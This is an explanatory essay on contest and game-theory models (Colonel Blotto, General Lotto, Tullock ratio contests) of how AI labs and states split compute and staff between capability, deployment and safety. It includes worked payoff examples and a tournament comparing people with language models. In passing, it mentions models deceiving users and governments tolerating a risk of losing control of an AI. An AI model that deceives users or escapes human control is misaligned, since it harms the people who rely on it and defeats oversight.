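# How AI labs and states divide limited resources between capability, deployment and safety: what contest models predict

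## One budget, several contests

Contest models describe mathematically how rivals spend scarce resources to win something valuable. Researchers have long used them to study election campaigns, advertising, patent races and war. Over about the past decade, a small literature has applied them to the companies and governments competing to build advanced artificial intelligence. These competitors must divide limited computing power, skilled staff and managerial attention between making AI systems more capable, deploying them and keeping them safe. Many people who worry about AI suspect that competition reduces the share that goes to safety. Researchers can use contest models to work out when it would, and by how much.

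### Three uses for the same chips

Take a single AI lab, meaning a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind that trains its own large models, and suppose that it controls ten thousand AI chips this month. It can run finished models for customers, which engineers call inference. It can train stronger models and test better ways of training them. Or it can do safety research, which aims to make those models less likely to cause harm. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds a model on this three-way split. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, writes it as

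x + s + i = 1,

where x is the fraction of the lab's compute that goes to capability research, s the fraction that goes to safety research and i the fraction that serves customers. An hour of a chip's time has one use. A lab that wants one more percentage point for safety has to take it from its customers or from its capability research.

The *safety share*, s, is here the fraction of all the lab's compute that goes to safety. Gan's scenario assumes a starting split of 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. Labs publish little about the real split, though Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported an estimate that less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Compute doubles every six months in Gan's scenario, so even a constant 5 percent share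 supports twice as much safety work half a year later.

Real chips are a little less interchangeable than the equation implies. In a stock-market filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", but also warns that it may end up holding infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. Spending on safety can also add to capability, since some safety research makes models more capable. People and attention divide in much the same way as chips. A researcher who spends the week testing a model for dangerous behaviour cannot use that time to develop a faster training method, and a board has limited meeting time.

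A *front* is one of several contests or tasks that draw on the same budget. Capability, deployment and safety are the three fronts here, and winning means something different on each.

In the capability contest, a lab wins by reaching a stronger model before its rivals do, which also brings commercial leadership. States compete for a larger and vaguer prize, which is to have the most powerful systems before a rival state does. The extreme case is *superintelligence*, an AI far beyond human ability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) considers a race for it, presumably between the United States and China, in which every party places enormous value on being first. Such a race would probably leave less time to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and it would also draw resources away from safety research.

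Deployment means getting AI systems into use. A lab that wins this contest gains customers and revenue, and a state that wins it has its economy, civil service and armed forces working with AI sooner than a rival's. Deployment competes openly with capability for resources. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, said in October 2026 that frontier research at Google DeepMind has priority for the company's chips, and that Google is "forgoing short-term revenues" as a result, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026).

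Safety differs from capability and deployment because success means preventing a catastrophe rather than beating a rival, and everyone benefits from that no matter who paid for it. The same is true between states. Yet *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises the possibility that officials would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable.

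### A race small enough to solve by hand

In game theory, a *contestant* is whoever controls a budget and decides how to divide it, in this case a lab or a state. The *budget* is the fixed stock of a resource that the contestant divides among its fronts. The *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for that contestant, and it need not be profit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. A payoff can include all of these, but it is much harder to know how much weight a real company gives each one.

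Suppose two labs have ten chips each. Each lab always uses four to serve customers and divides the other six between capability and safety. A cautious lab puts three into each, so 30 percent of its chips go to safety. A fast lab puts five into capability and one into safety, so 10 percent of its chips go to safety.

The lab that first reaches a stronger model wins a prize worth 100. If both labs divide their chips in the same way, each has an even chance of winning. If one is fast and the other cautious, the fast one wins with a probability of 75 percent. A catastrophe would destroy the prize for both. The chance of avoiding one is 80 percent if both labs are cautious, 70 percent if only one is, and 60 percent if neither is. Each lab's payoff is then 100, times its chance of winning, times the chance that no catastrophe occurs. (The figures are invented, and serve only to show the mechanism.)

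| Payoff to Lab A, payoff to Lab B | Lab B is cautious | Lab B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A is cautious | 40, 40 | 17.5, 52.5 |
| Lab A is fast | 52.5, 17.5 | 30, 30 |

A *best response* is the division that gives a contestant its highest payoff, given what the others do. If Lab B is cautious, Lab A gets 40 by being cautious too and 52.5 by being fast. If Lab B is fast, Lab A gets 17.5 by being cautious and 30 by being fast. The fast division is therefore Lab A's best response either way, and the same is true for Lab B.

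A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no contestant can gain by changing only their own choice. When the choices are how rivals divide their budgets, it is called a *racing equilibrium*. In this game's only Nash equilibrium, both labs go fast and each gets a payoff of 30. Both would be better off with the outcome that gives them 40 each, but neither can reach it alone.

Whether racing leads the labs to neglect safety in this example depends on how much a lead improves a lab's odds of winning, which contest theorists call decisiveness. Suppose the danger and the prize stay the same, but the fast lab beats a cautious one with a probability of 55 percent instead of 75. Against a cautious rival, speed now brings 38.5 and caution 40. Against a fast rival, speed brings 30 and caution 31.5. Caution is therefore the best response in both cases, and the equilibrium is the outcome that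 both labs prefer. The best response switches from speed to caution when the fast lab's probability of winning falls below four sevenths, or about 57 percent.

In some contests, a rival can exploit any predictable division of the budget, so players must randomise in equilibrium. The best-known examples are Colonel Blotto games, in which whichever side commits more force to a front wins it outright.

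### Budgets that lapse and effort that costs money

The ten chips in the example are a fixed budget. A lab saves nothing by leaving one idle, so its only decision is where each chip goes. In many other contests, the contestants buy their effort as they go and can keep whatever money they don't spend. *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs* (Kaźmierowski, 2025) compares these two arrangements and gives a small example in which the choice between them makes a large difference.

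Two players compete on two battlefields, and each may send up to two units. Whoever sends more units to a battlefield gains 1 there, the other player loses 1, and a tie gives both nothing. With a use-it-or-lose-it budget, both players send everything they have, and whatever one gains the other loses. If each unit instead costs 1, then sending nothing, sending one unit to a single battlefield, and sending one to each all become equilibrium strategies, but sending both units to the same battlefield never is. If both players send one unit to each battlefield, they tie everywhere and each ends up 2 worse off than if both had sent nothing. Rivals who pay for each unit can therefore waste resources by spending too much in total, whereas rivals with a fixed budget can only put their resources in the wrong places.

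The two kinds of game are nonetheless closely related. Kaźmierowski proves that a contest with costs has the same equilibria as a fixed-budget contest with one extra battlefield. Units that a player decides not to buy are treated as sent to that battlefield, where the player's payoff is the money saved. The price of a unit therefore determines how many units the players hold back. In all the contests he computed, which were between equally matched players, the number of units used followed a simple rule. With four battlefields and up to 40 units available, the rule gives 8 units in use when a unit costs 0.4, and 24 when it costs 0.16.

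For an AI lab, this distinction determines where extra capability effort comes from. If the prize for capability rises, a lab with a fixed stock of chips can respond only by taking some from its customers or from safety research, while a lab that can buy or rent more chips may leave both alone. Suppose the second lab has 100 chips, uses 5 for safety, and rents another 100 for training. Safety's share of its compute falls from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, although no safety experiment has stopped. Whether this counts as neglect depends on whether more capable models need more safety work. In Gan's model, the danger rises with capability, so the same amount of safety work would cover less of it.

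Which description fits AI compute depends mostly on how far ahead one looks. According to EconoTimes, Pichai said that Google's present supply reflects choices he made in 2024, that the company plans two to three years ahead, and that a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to secure capacity for 2027. So a lab's stock of chips is close to fixed within a given year, but over three years the lab can buy more. Long-term contracts also fix much of the spending in advance. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud computing and owes much of that sum however little it uses. Once a lab has signed such a contract, it saves almost nothing by leaving a chip idle.

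A lab's computing budget is not entirely fixed in the short run, because the lab may be able to rent out capacity it doesn't use. Brokers have told reporters that some AI startups appear to have committed to more servers than they now need, and The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* says they are renting out the surplus. When a lab can do this, an unused chip-hour has a price, and the model with costs applies even in the short run. For the largest labs in 2026, with demand well ahead of supply, a fixed budget seems the better first approximation for decisions within a year or so, but it is a poor one for decisions about the next data centre.

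### Less than they would choose together

In a contest model, the natural benchmark for judging whether a lab spends "too little" on safety is the *joint optimum*, the division of resources that gives the contestants the largest total payoff. In the table above, the two payoffs add up to 80 when both labs are cautious, 70 when one is, and 60 when neither is. Each total is 100 times the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. Who wins doesn't affect the total, because winning only moves the prize from one lab to the other. When Lab A abandons caution while Lab B stays cautious, Lab A gains 12.5 and Lab B loses 22.5, but Lab A has no reason to count Lab B's loss.

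The question for all contest models of AI safety is under what conditions contestants who each choose the best division of their own budget, given what the others do, spend a smaller share on safety than they would if they chose together.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies nearly the same question for the pace of development. The paper compares labs that each choose their own research share with labs that all follow the single share that maximises their combined payoff. A lab that chooses alone gets the whole benefit of better odds in the race but bears only part of the danger its speed adds. Under the common rule, the labs speed up or slow down together, so none improves its odds, and the choice of share takes account of the danger to all of them. Earlier arrival still has some value in Gan's model even when nobody gets ahead, because the labs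 prefer rewards sooner. The toy race leaves that out, so it understates what the pair would lose by being cautious.

The joint optimum is the best outcome for the contestants as a group, but Gan points out that it leaves out what customers gain and what people outside the labs would lose in a catastrophe. A benchmark that includes them is a *social optimum*, and it can differ greatly from what the labs would agree among themselves.

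"Too little safety" can also mean too little time for safety knowledge to build up. In Gan's race, each lab's safety share is fixed, and the labs choose how much compute goes to capability research. A slower lab gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new level of capability arrives. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose only their speed, from a full pause to the maximum, while a safety threshold rises steadily whatever they do. The firms can't divert resources from safety, but they can advance faster than the threshold rises. Other models are closer to the toy race because they let firms divide resources directly between speed and safety. A result about one kind of shortfall may not hold for the other.

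Unlike those models, many of the general results on dividing a budget among several fronts were not developed for AI. The Colonel Blotto game dates from 1921, and *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) describes its uses in elections, advertising, communication networks and the defence of computer systems. Applying the game to AI safety mostly means extending these general results to a new case, but it requires at least one change. In the classic game, the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so no other way of dividing their budgets would leave both better off. Safety can fall short of the joint optimum only if the players' choices can change that total, as they do in the race between Lab A and Lab B by affecting the risk of catastrophe.

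## Fronts won outright by the larger force: Colonel Blotto and General Lotto games

In a Colonel Blotto game, two players divide fixed budgets among several fronts, and whoever sends more to a front wins all of it. Call the budgets X and Y, and number the fronts from 1 to n. Front i has the same value, vᵢ, for both players. The first player sends an amount xᵢ to it, the second sends yᵢ, and neither knows the other's plan in advance. No amount can be negative, and each player's total must stay within the budget:

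x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ X and y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ ≤ Y.

The first player's payoff is the total value of the fronts where xᵢ exceeds yᵢ, plus half the value of any tied fronts. The second player gets the rest. Unused resources are worth nothing.

A *contest success function* is the rule that turns the players' efforts on a front into their chances of winning it. The Blotto rule is the most decisive possible, since a lead of one chip wins the front with certainty, whereas a small lead only improves the odds in the ratio contests of the next section.

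### Why a fixed plan loses

Suppose two labs have 12 chips each and compete on three fronts of equal value. Lab A sends 4 chips to each front. If Lab B expects this, it can abandon the first front, send 6 chips to each of the other two, and win both. But Lab B's split of 0, 6 and 6 would lose two fronts to a rival that sends 3, 0 and 9.

The same trick works against every fixed plan. The rival gives up the front where the plan is strongest, matches it on the other two, and adds the saved chips there. Afiouni, Černý and colleagues (2025) point out in *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* that each player wants to win fronts narrowly or lose them badly. A narrow win wastes few chips, and a bad loss means the rival has wasted many.

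The solution is a *mixed strategy*, which means choosing among plans at random, with fixed probabilities. With 12 chips and three equal fronts, a lab can randomize so that each front is equally likely to get any amount from 0 to 8, while the three amounts always add up to 12. A rival then wins a front a quarter of the time if it sends 2 chips there, and half the time if it sends 4. Each chip adds one eighth to the rival's chance of winning a front, so a rival with 12 chips wins one and a half fronts on average and can't do better by dividing them differently.

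Randomising protects a player because the rival can't tell where the effort will go. A secret budget can have the same effect, so a randomised strategy can describe the behaviour of a lab that doesn't choose at random.

### From Borel to Roberson

The French mathematician Émile Borel posed the game in 1921. Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*, credit the first solution, for three equal fronts and equal budgets, to a 1938 book by Borel and Jean Ville, although Paarporn and Marden date it to Borel's original paper. The colonel got his name at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation then working for the US Air Force. Gross and Wagner solved the game there for two fronts with any budgets in *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game* (1950). They also solved it with equal budgets for any number of equal fronts and for three fronts of different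 values.

Their solution for three unequal fronts is geometric. Blotto draws a triangle with side lengths proportional to the fronts' values, inscribes a circle in it and raises a hemisphere on the circle. He picks a random point on the hemisphere's surface and projects it vertically onto the triangle. Lines from the projected point to the corners divide the triangle into three smaller ones, one on each front's side, and he allocates his forces in proportion to their areas. Because of a property of the sphere, the point's distance from each side is equally likely to take any value from zero to the circle's diameter. Each front therefore gets a random amount between zero and a cap proportional to its value.

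If capability, deployment and safety are worth 45, 35 and 20, they get on average 45, 35 and 20 percent of the budget. But the method works only if the three values can be the sides of a triangle, and 60, 30 and 10 can't, because 60 is more than the other two combined. Gross and Wagner show that Blotto should then put his whole budget into the most valuable front. Two equally matched labs would both spend everything on capability, tie on every front, and get 50 each. A lab that moved a single chip to safety would win the 10 points for safety but lose the 60 for capability. So if capability's value rises from just under half of the total to just over half, safety's predicted share of the budget can fall from an amount proportional to its value to zero.

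Roberson (2006), in *The Colonel Blotto game*, first solved the game for unequal budgets and three or more fronts of equal value. The game is hard to solve because each side must randomize how much it spends on each front while keeping the total equal to its budget. As the weaker side's budget shrinks, it concentrates on fewer fronts, chosen at random. If there are n fronts and the weaker side has less than 1/n of the stronger side's budget, the stronger side can win every front by spending more on each than the weaker side's entire budget.

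Kovenock and Roberson's results for fronts of different values cover only some combinations of budgets. When forces come in whole units, such as soldiers, there is still no general formula, but Kaźmierowski describes methods that let a computer solve any particular game in a reasonable time.

### A budget that binds only on average

Much recent work avoids the problem by relaxing the budget. In a *General Lotto game*, a player may overspend on some occasions as long as the average stays within the budget. Hart (2008), in *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games*, introduced and solved the version with whole units. When forces can be divided freely, the payoffs follow a short formula. If X is the smaller budget, then

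- the weaker side wins X/(2Y) of the total value, and
- the stronger side wins 1 − X/(2Y).

For a player with the larger budget X, the same rule gives 1 − Y/(2X). The number of fronts and their separate values don't affect this result.

If X = 1 and Y = 2, and the fronts are worth 60, 30 and 10, the formula gives the weaker side 25, a quarter of the total value, and the stronger side 75. The weaker side's share of the value is smaller than its one-third share of the resources. These figures come from Kovenock and Roberson's equilibrium, in which the stronger side spends a random amount on each front, with every value from zero to a cap equally likely. The weaker side spends nothing on each front half the time and otherwise draws from the same range as its rival.

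| Front | Value | Range of spending | Stronger side's average | Weaker side's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 60 | 0 to 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Deployment | 30 | 0 to 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Safety | 10 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The weaker side commits resources to each front half the time and has an even chance of winning when it does, so it wins each front with probability one quarter. It can't improve on this by moving resources between fronts, because a unit is worth 25 on each of them (60/2.4 on capability, 30/1.2 on deployment and 10/0.4 on safety).

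Each side's average spending on a front is therefore proportional to the front's value. Both sides put an average of 60, 30 and 10 percent of their budgets into the three fronts, although one budget is twice the other. In this model, a lab's safety share (here, the fraction of its whole budget) depends on how much it values safety, not on the size of its budget.

This prediction is very different from Gross and Wagner's result for the same values and equal budgets, in which safety gets nothing. The whole difference comes from whether the budget binds every time or only on average. A budget that binds only on average suits money, which a lab can save in one quarter and spend in the next. It suits compute less well, because a lab can't store unused chip-hours.

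The contrast fades when there are many fronts. Suppose capability consists of six contests worth 10 each, perhaps in coding, mathematics and so on, while deployment consists of three such contests and safety of one. With ten equal fronts and equal budgets, Gross and Wagner's solution gives each front a tenth of the budget on average, so the split is again 60, 30 and 10 percent, even though the budget is fixed. For unequal budgets, Paarporn and Marden regard the Lotto formula as an accurate approximation when there are about ten or more fronts. With few fronts, the fixed budget hurts the weaker side. When X = 1, Y = 2 and there are three equal fronts, a formula in *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game* (Roberson and Kvasov, 2008) implies that the weaker side wins two ninths of the value, about 22 percent, compared with 25 percent in the Lotto game.

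Applying either game to a lab requires deciding whether capability is one large prize or many smaller ones. If the first lab to build superintelligence would win nearly everything, a single prize describes the contest better, and the prediction for safety is much worse.

### Neglect that costs nobody anything

Both games can explain why a front gets few resources. But they are *constant-sum*, meaning that the two payoffs always add up to the same total, so neither can represent both sides losing when they neglect a front. If two equal labs spend 10 percent of their budgets on safety and then both cut this to 1 percent, one of them still wins the safety front and its 10 points. A rule that forced both labs to spend more on safety could help one only at the other's expense.

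A Blotto game misrepresents safety by treating it as something one lab takes from another. If Lab A finds a way to stop its models from deceiving users, Lab B doesn't become less safe, and may well become safer by copying the method. A reputation for being the safest lab fits a Blotto front better, since only one lab can have it. But a lab could win that reputation with very little effort if its rivals made even less. A model of underinvestment has to treat safety as an outcome that everyone shares.

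The game is also no longer constant-sum when players keep whatever they don't spend, as in Roberson and Kvasov's version and Kaźmierowski's game with costs, but this produces a different kind of loss. If the fronts are worth 100 in total and each player has at least 50 to spend, each spends 50 on average. Their combined spending then equals the value of the whole prize, so each has an expected payoff of zero.

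Kovenock and Roberson let the players disagree about what the fronts are worth. In their example, two players with equal budgets agree about fronts that make up a tenth of the value. Each player values half of the remaining fronts nine times as highly as the other does. If each took the fronts it valued more and they shared the others equally, each would get 0.86 out of a possible 1. The game has five equilibria, all with a lower combined total than this. Both players get 0.82 in the best equilibrium, while in the most lopsided one gets 0.93 and the other 0.54, which is about 15 percent less in total than they could have had.

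Labs may well value fronts differently, with one caring most about business customers and another about scientific prestige. They could then gain by specialising, but the loss they would avoid comes from fighting over the wrong fronts and doesn't involve a catastrophe.

### One attacker and many weak points

Some safety work does have an opponent. A lab that protects its model weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to run the model) competes against whoever is trying to steal them, and a lab that tries to prevent criminal misuse of its models competes against the criminals. In such cases the defender often has to hold every weak point, because the attacker needs only one.

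Paarporn and Marden give the solution for a Lotto game of this kind. The defender has a budget of X, the attacker has Y, and there are n weak points. If X is less than nY, the defender holds all of them with a probability of

X/(2nY).

If X is at least nY, the defender succeeds with probability 1 − nY/(2X). This is the same as the defender's payoff in an ordinary Lotto game against an opponent with n times the attacker's budget. With equal budgets, the defender succeeds 25 percent of the time if there are two weak points and 5 percent of the time if there are ten. With ten weak points, the defender needs ten times the attacker's budget for an even chance and fifty times for a 90 percent chance.

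The reason is that the attacker puts everything into one weak point, chosen at random, while the defender has to cover them all equally. With equal budgets and ten weak points, one equilibrium strategy for the defender is to leave every point undefended nine times out of ten and spend an average of ten times its budget the rest of the time. No real security team could work like that, and the strategy is possible only because the budget limits average spending. A strict budget would hardly help the defender, though, because an attacker with equal forces could send them all to one point and get through unless the defender had put everything there too.

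How a lab arranges its defences can matter more than how much it spends. The 5 percent figure assumes ten separate ways in. If a thief instead has to break through ten barriers one after another, and the lab can stop the theft at any of them, the thief is the one with a 5 percent chance of success when budgets are equal. A lab can therefore improve its odds by closing off entrances or adding layers, without taking more compute or staff from capability.

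Another way to model a weak point is to set the defender's payoff equal to its expected result on its worst front. Afiouni and colleagues show that such a game may have no equilibrium when both sides divide forces among the fronts. If only the defender has forces to divide, and they come in whole units, an equilibrium exists and a computer can find it quickly.

### How people and language models play

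Equilibrium play in these games requires carefully balanced randomness, and people seem to simplify the problem. *Colonel Blotto's Top Secret Files*, an early version of the best-known experiment, reports on web tournaments with 6,500 participants. Arad and Rubinstein, in *Multi-Dimensional Iterative Reasoning in Action*, explain the results by supposing that players decide separately about features of a plan, such as how many fronts to contest seriously, instead of comparing whole plans. To test this idea, Arad and Penczynski (2024), in *Multi-dimensional reasoning in competitive resource allocation games*, had people play in teams of two and studied the messages teammates exchanged before choosing. They found that the vast majority of players did think about features.

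In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) compared people with language models. Each player divided 100 campaign trips among nine states of equal weight, and the player who won more states won the match. Every plan played every other plan once. The first tournament had 205 plans, all from people. The second added one plan from each of several language models, and the third matched 207 human plans against 207 from models.

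People took all top ten places in each of the three tournaments. The winning plan in the first sent 4, 13, 3, 17, 21, 3, 21, 5 and 13 trips to the nine states, and scored 166 points from 204 matches. It concentrated on five states, just enough for a majority, and sent a few trips to each of the others, which could win any state an opponent had abandoned. About half of the human plans in each tournament had exactly five states with more than 11 trips. After adjusting for age, education and occupation, the researchers found that these plans scored 34 to 44 points more than plans with only one such state, a group that includes the nearly even split.

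The language models chose the nearly even split and similar plans far more often than people did. In the third tournament, 27 percent of the models' plans had only one state with more than 11 trips, compared with 7 percent of the human plans. People did slightly better in that tournament, winning an average of 4.63 states per match to the models' 4.37.

The differences among the models were much larger. Each plan played 413 matches, so the average score had to be 206.5. Plans from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294 and plans from OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 277, while two of Meta's Llama models averaged around 70. The best human plan scored 357. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and each had to commit to a plan without seeing any match results, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

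It's hard to judge from this tournament how close anyone came to equilibrium. The winner needed a majority of states, not the largest total value, and Paarporn and Marden note that theorists have worked out exact equilibrium strategies for that rule only with three fronts. The clearest support for the theory comes from older experiments with unequal budgets, cited by Dagaev and colleagues. In these, players with smaller budgets tended to concentrate on some fronts and leave others empty, much as the weaker side does in equilibrium.

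For AI labs, the most important Blotto prediction is that a low-value front gets a small share of resources or none. Dagaev and colleagues' tournaments can't test this, because all nine states counted equally. They do provide evidence on another assumption of contest models, that players respond to their rivals. The participants knew that language models would join the second and third tournaments, yet they hardly changed their plans. They were volunteers playing for signed books, and a lab's managers have far more reason to study their competitors. But if managers also settle on a split that looks sensible and keep to it, a change in one lab's budget will affect how other labs divide their resources less than the equilibrium predicts.

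## Fronts won by odds: how stakes and decisiveness set the division

Few fronts in AI go entirely to whichever lab spends slightly more. The lab with the most research compute can still choose the wrong training method, and a smaller rival usually keeps some customers. Contest theorists model such fronts with rules under which extra effort improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it.

### Two ways to turn effort into odds

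The most common rule is the ratio form, which economists often call the Tullock contest after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study competition for government favours. If a contestant puts effort x into a front and its only rival puts in y, the contestant wins with probability

xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ).

With more contestants, the denominator is the sum of each contestant's effort raised to the power r. The exponent r measures the front's decisiveness. A lab that spends twice as much as its rival wins 59 percent of the time if r is 0.5, 67 percent if r is 1, and 89 percent if r is 3. When r is zero the contest is a pure lottery, and as r grows without limit it turns into the Blotto rule, as Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya point out in *Contest Functions*. The formula can also describe shares of a market instead of chances of winning all of it.

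Jia and colleagues give a good argument for using the exponent r = 1 for research, which they take from the economists Baye and Hoppe. Suppose every experiment produces an idea of random quality, and the lab with the best idea wins. Each experiment is equally likely to produce the best idea, so a lab that runs 60 of the 100 experiments wins 60 percent of the time. This assumes that experiments are independent, which is doubtful when one success speeds up the next. Paarporn and Marden recommend the same exponent for competition over markets, where rewards are partial and each extra dollar brings in less than the last.

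The other common rule is the logit form, in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two efforts:

1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x))).

Here k measures decisiveness. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived both forms from short lists of assumptions. The main difference is that the odds stay the same in the ratio form when both sides double their efforts, and in the logit form when both sides add the same amount.

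| Effort of Lab A and Lab B | A's chance, ratio form (r = 1) | A's chance, logit form (k = 0.07) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 10 | 67% | 67% |
| 110 and 100 | 52% | 67% |
| 200 and 100 | 67% | 99.9% |
| 10 and 0 | 100% | 67% |

The last row matters for safety. Under the ratio form, a lab that spends nothing loses the whole front to a rival that spends anything. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, thought this reasonable for something like a battle on open ground with full information, but preferred the logit form where information is poor or the loser has somewhere to hide. The logit form seems closer to the truth for safety, because a lab that spends nothing on showing that its models are safe would still keep the customers who never compare labs.

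It also suits a lead measured in months. In Gan's model of the race, three labs compete for a commercial prize, and a logit rule with k at about 0.075 per month converts their arrival dates into chances of winning. A one-month lead over both rivals raises a lab's chance from 33 to 35 percent, and a one-year lead raises it to 55 percent. This k is the value at which the labs in the model choose to put half of their compute into capability research, as the scenario assumes they do. Gan did not estimate it from market data.

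Gan's figure can be converted into a decisiveness for compute, because a logit contest over the logarithm of effort is equivalent to a ratio contest. In the calibration, a lab that cuts research from 50 to 25 percent of its compute arrives after 22.1 months instead of 18. That delay lowers its chance of winning about as much as the same cut would in a ratio contest with r at roughly 0.4. So even a race that draws half of all compute into research needn't be very decisive with respect to compute.

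### Equal returns on every front

Suppose two labs have the same budget B, and winning front j is worth Vⱼ to the winner alone. If a lab spends xⱼ there and has a chance pⱼ of winning, one more unit of effort is worth

rⱼ Vⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / xⱼ.

A lab that earns more from the last chip on one front than on another should move chips towards the first until the returns are equal. In equilibrium two identical labs divide their budgets identically, so every pⱼ is one half and the return on front j is rⱼVⱼ/(4xⱼ). These returns can be equal on all fronts only if spending is proportional to rⱼ times Vⱼ:

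xⱼ = B × rⱼVⱼ / (r₁V₁ + r₂V₂ + … + rₙVₙ).

*Multi-Item Contests* (Robson, 2005) derives this division as a special case of a more general formula, for values of r up to 1. *Stochastic asymmetric Blotto games* (Duffy and Matros, 2015) shows that when r is 1 on every front, each contestant will divide its budget in proportion to the prizes, however many contestants there are and whatever their budgets. Duffy and Matros credit the two-player version to a 1958 paper by Lawrence Friedman on advertising. *The lottery Blotto game* (Osório, 2013) extends the two-player analysis to contestants who disagree about what the fronts are worth.

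Suppose the capability prize is worth 6, the deployment prize 3 and the safety prize 1, where the safety prize is the extra business that goes to the lab with the best reputation for safety. With r = 1 on every front, each lab spends 60 percent of its budget on capability, 30 percent on deployment and 10 percent on safety. Now suppose customers can hardly tell a safe model from an unsafe one, so r on the safety front is only 0.5. The products of r and V are then 6, 3 and 0.5, and the division becomes about 63, 32 and 5 percent. Safety's share falls by almost half, even though the safety prize is as large as before, because better safety work does less to win it.

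With equal budgets and the same three values, neither lab spends anything on safety in Gross and Wagner's solution to the Blotto game. The ratio form can't produce that result, because if neither lab spent anything on safety, either could win the whole front with a single chip. Robson removes this feature by giving contestants a head start, which counts as effort but uses none of their budget. An established lab's reputation for safety could work this way. If each lab has 100 chips and a reputation worth 5 chips, it spends 5.5 chips on safety instead of 10. If the reputation is worth more than about 11 chips, it spends none.

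A small reward for safety may then have no effect. With a head start worth 20 chips, the safety prize would have to rise from 1 to more than 1.8 before either lab moved any chips to safety. Whether commercial demand for safe products raises safety spending therefore depends partly on how far labs can rely on their existing reputations.

In Robson's solution, as in the General Lotto game, labs with unequal budgets divide them in the same percentages, but those percentages can change as the gap between the budgets grows. When r is 0.5 for safety and 1 for capability and deployment, both labs put 5.3 percent of their budgets into safety if the budgets are equal, 5.7 percent if one is twice the other, and about 11 percent if one is ten times the other. With a tenfold gap, the contests for capability and deployment are so lopsided that extra chips there do little for either lab.

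Real contestants may depart from these proportions. In an experiment reported in *Focality and Asymmetry in Multi-battle Contests*, people playing this kind of game spent more than the equilibrium amount on fronts that stood out, especially those that stood out for their value. If lab managers do the same, the least valuable front will get less than its proportional share.

The rule also assumes that contestants want the largest total on average. Duffy and Matros consider two players who care only about winning more than half of the total value, as in a US presidential election. With prizes of 6, 3 and 1, winning capability alone secures a majority, so both players put everything into it. A government that cares only about finishing ahead of its rival would behave much the same way.

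### When decisiveness exceeds one

The proportional division is reliable only when r is at most 1, where each additional chip on a front adds less than the one before. Above 1, as Hirshleifer explains, the first chips bring increasing returns. A token effort against a serious rival is then nearly useless, and a lab may do better to give up a front.

Suppose r is 3 on all three fronts and both labs follow the 60/30/10 division. If one lab abandons safety, it gives up an even chance at a prize of 1, an expected loss of 0.5. It can move those ten chips to the other two fronts and put 11 percent more than its rival on each, which raises its chance of winning each from 50 to almost 58 percent, an expected gain of 0.71. The rival can then win the safety front with a few chips and use the rest elsewhere, which returns both labs to the Blotto chase, where a counter-plan can beat any fixed plan. In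 this example the lab gains from abandoning safety once r passes about 2.1, so proportional division can still hold when r is slightly above 1, but it is no longer guaranteed.

*Equilibrium Architecture in Multi-Battle Contests with Count-Dependent Prizes* (2026) studies contests with identical fronts in which the prize depends on how many fronts a contestant wins. Even when decisiveness is low (r no higher than 1), both sides may have to randomise their total effort, though they always spread it evenly across the fronts.

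If capability is close to a winner-take-all race, its r could be well above 1, and the Blotto results are then a better guide than the proportional rule. The proportional rule suits a market where several labs sell similar models and a small lead wins only a few more customers.

### Several kinds of effort, one prize

A bank choosing an AI supplier considers both ability and safety before signing a single contract. *Multi-activity contests* (Arbatskaya and Mialon, 2010) models two contestants who use different kinds of effort to compete for a single prize. A contestant's strength is the product of its efforts, each raised to its own exponent. Its chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both contestants' strengths. The contestants buy effort at a constant price and keep whatever they don't spend.

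In equilibrium, each contestant's spending on an activity equals the activity's exponent, times the value of the prize, times p(1 − p), where p is either contestant's chance of winning. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and the exponents are 0.6 for capability and 0.2 for safety. Two evenly matched labs then each spend 15 on capability and 5 on safety. If one lab is strong enough to win three times out of four, each spends only 11.25 on capability and 3.75 on safety, because extra effort is less likely to change the result.

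A common rule, such as a limit on research compute, could almost remove capability from this contest. Arbatskaya and Mialon prove that such a restriction raises effort on the remaining activities if and only if it makes the contest more even. Between evenly matched labs, safety spending stays at 5 and the labs keep the money they save. If Lab A was winning three times out of four solely because of its strength in capability, the limit makes the labs equal and safety spending rises from 3.75 to 5. But if Lab B had an advantage in safety that exactly offset Lab A's advantage in capability, the limit leaves Lab B far ahead and safety spending falls from 5 to 3.75.

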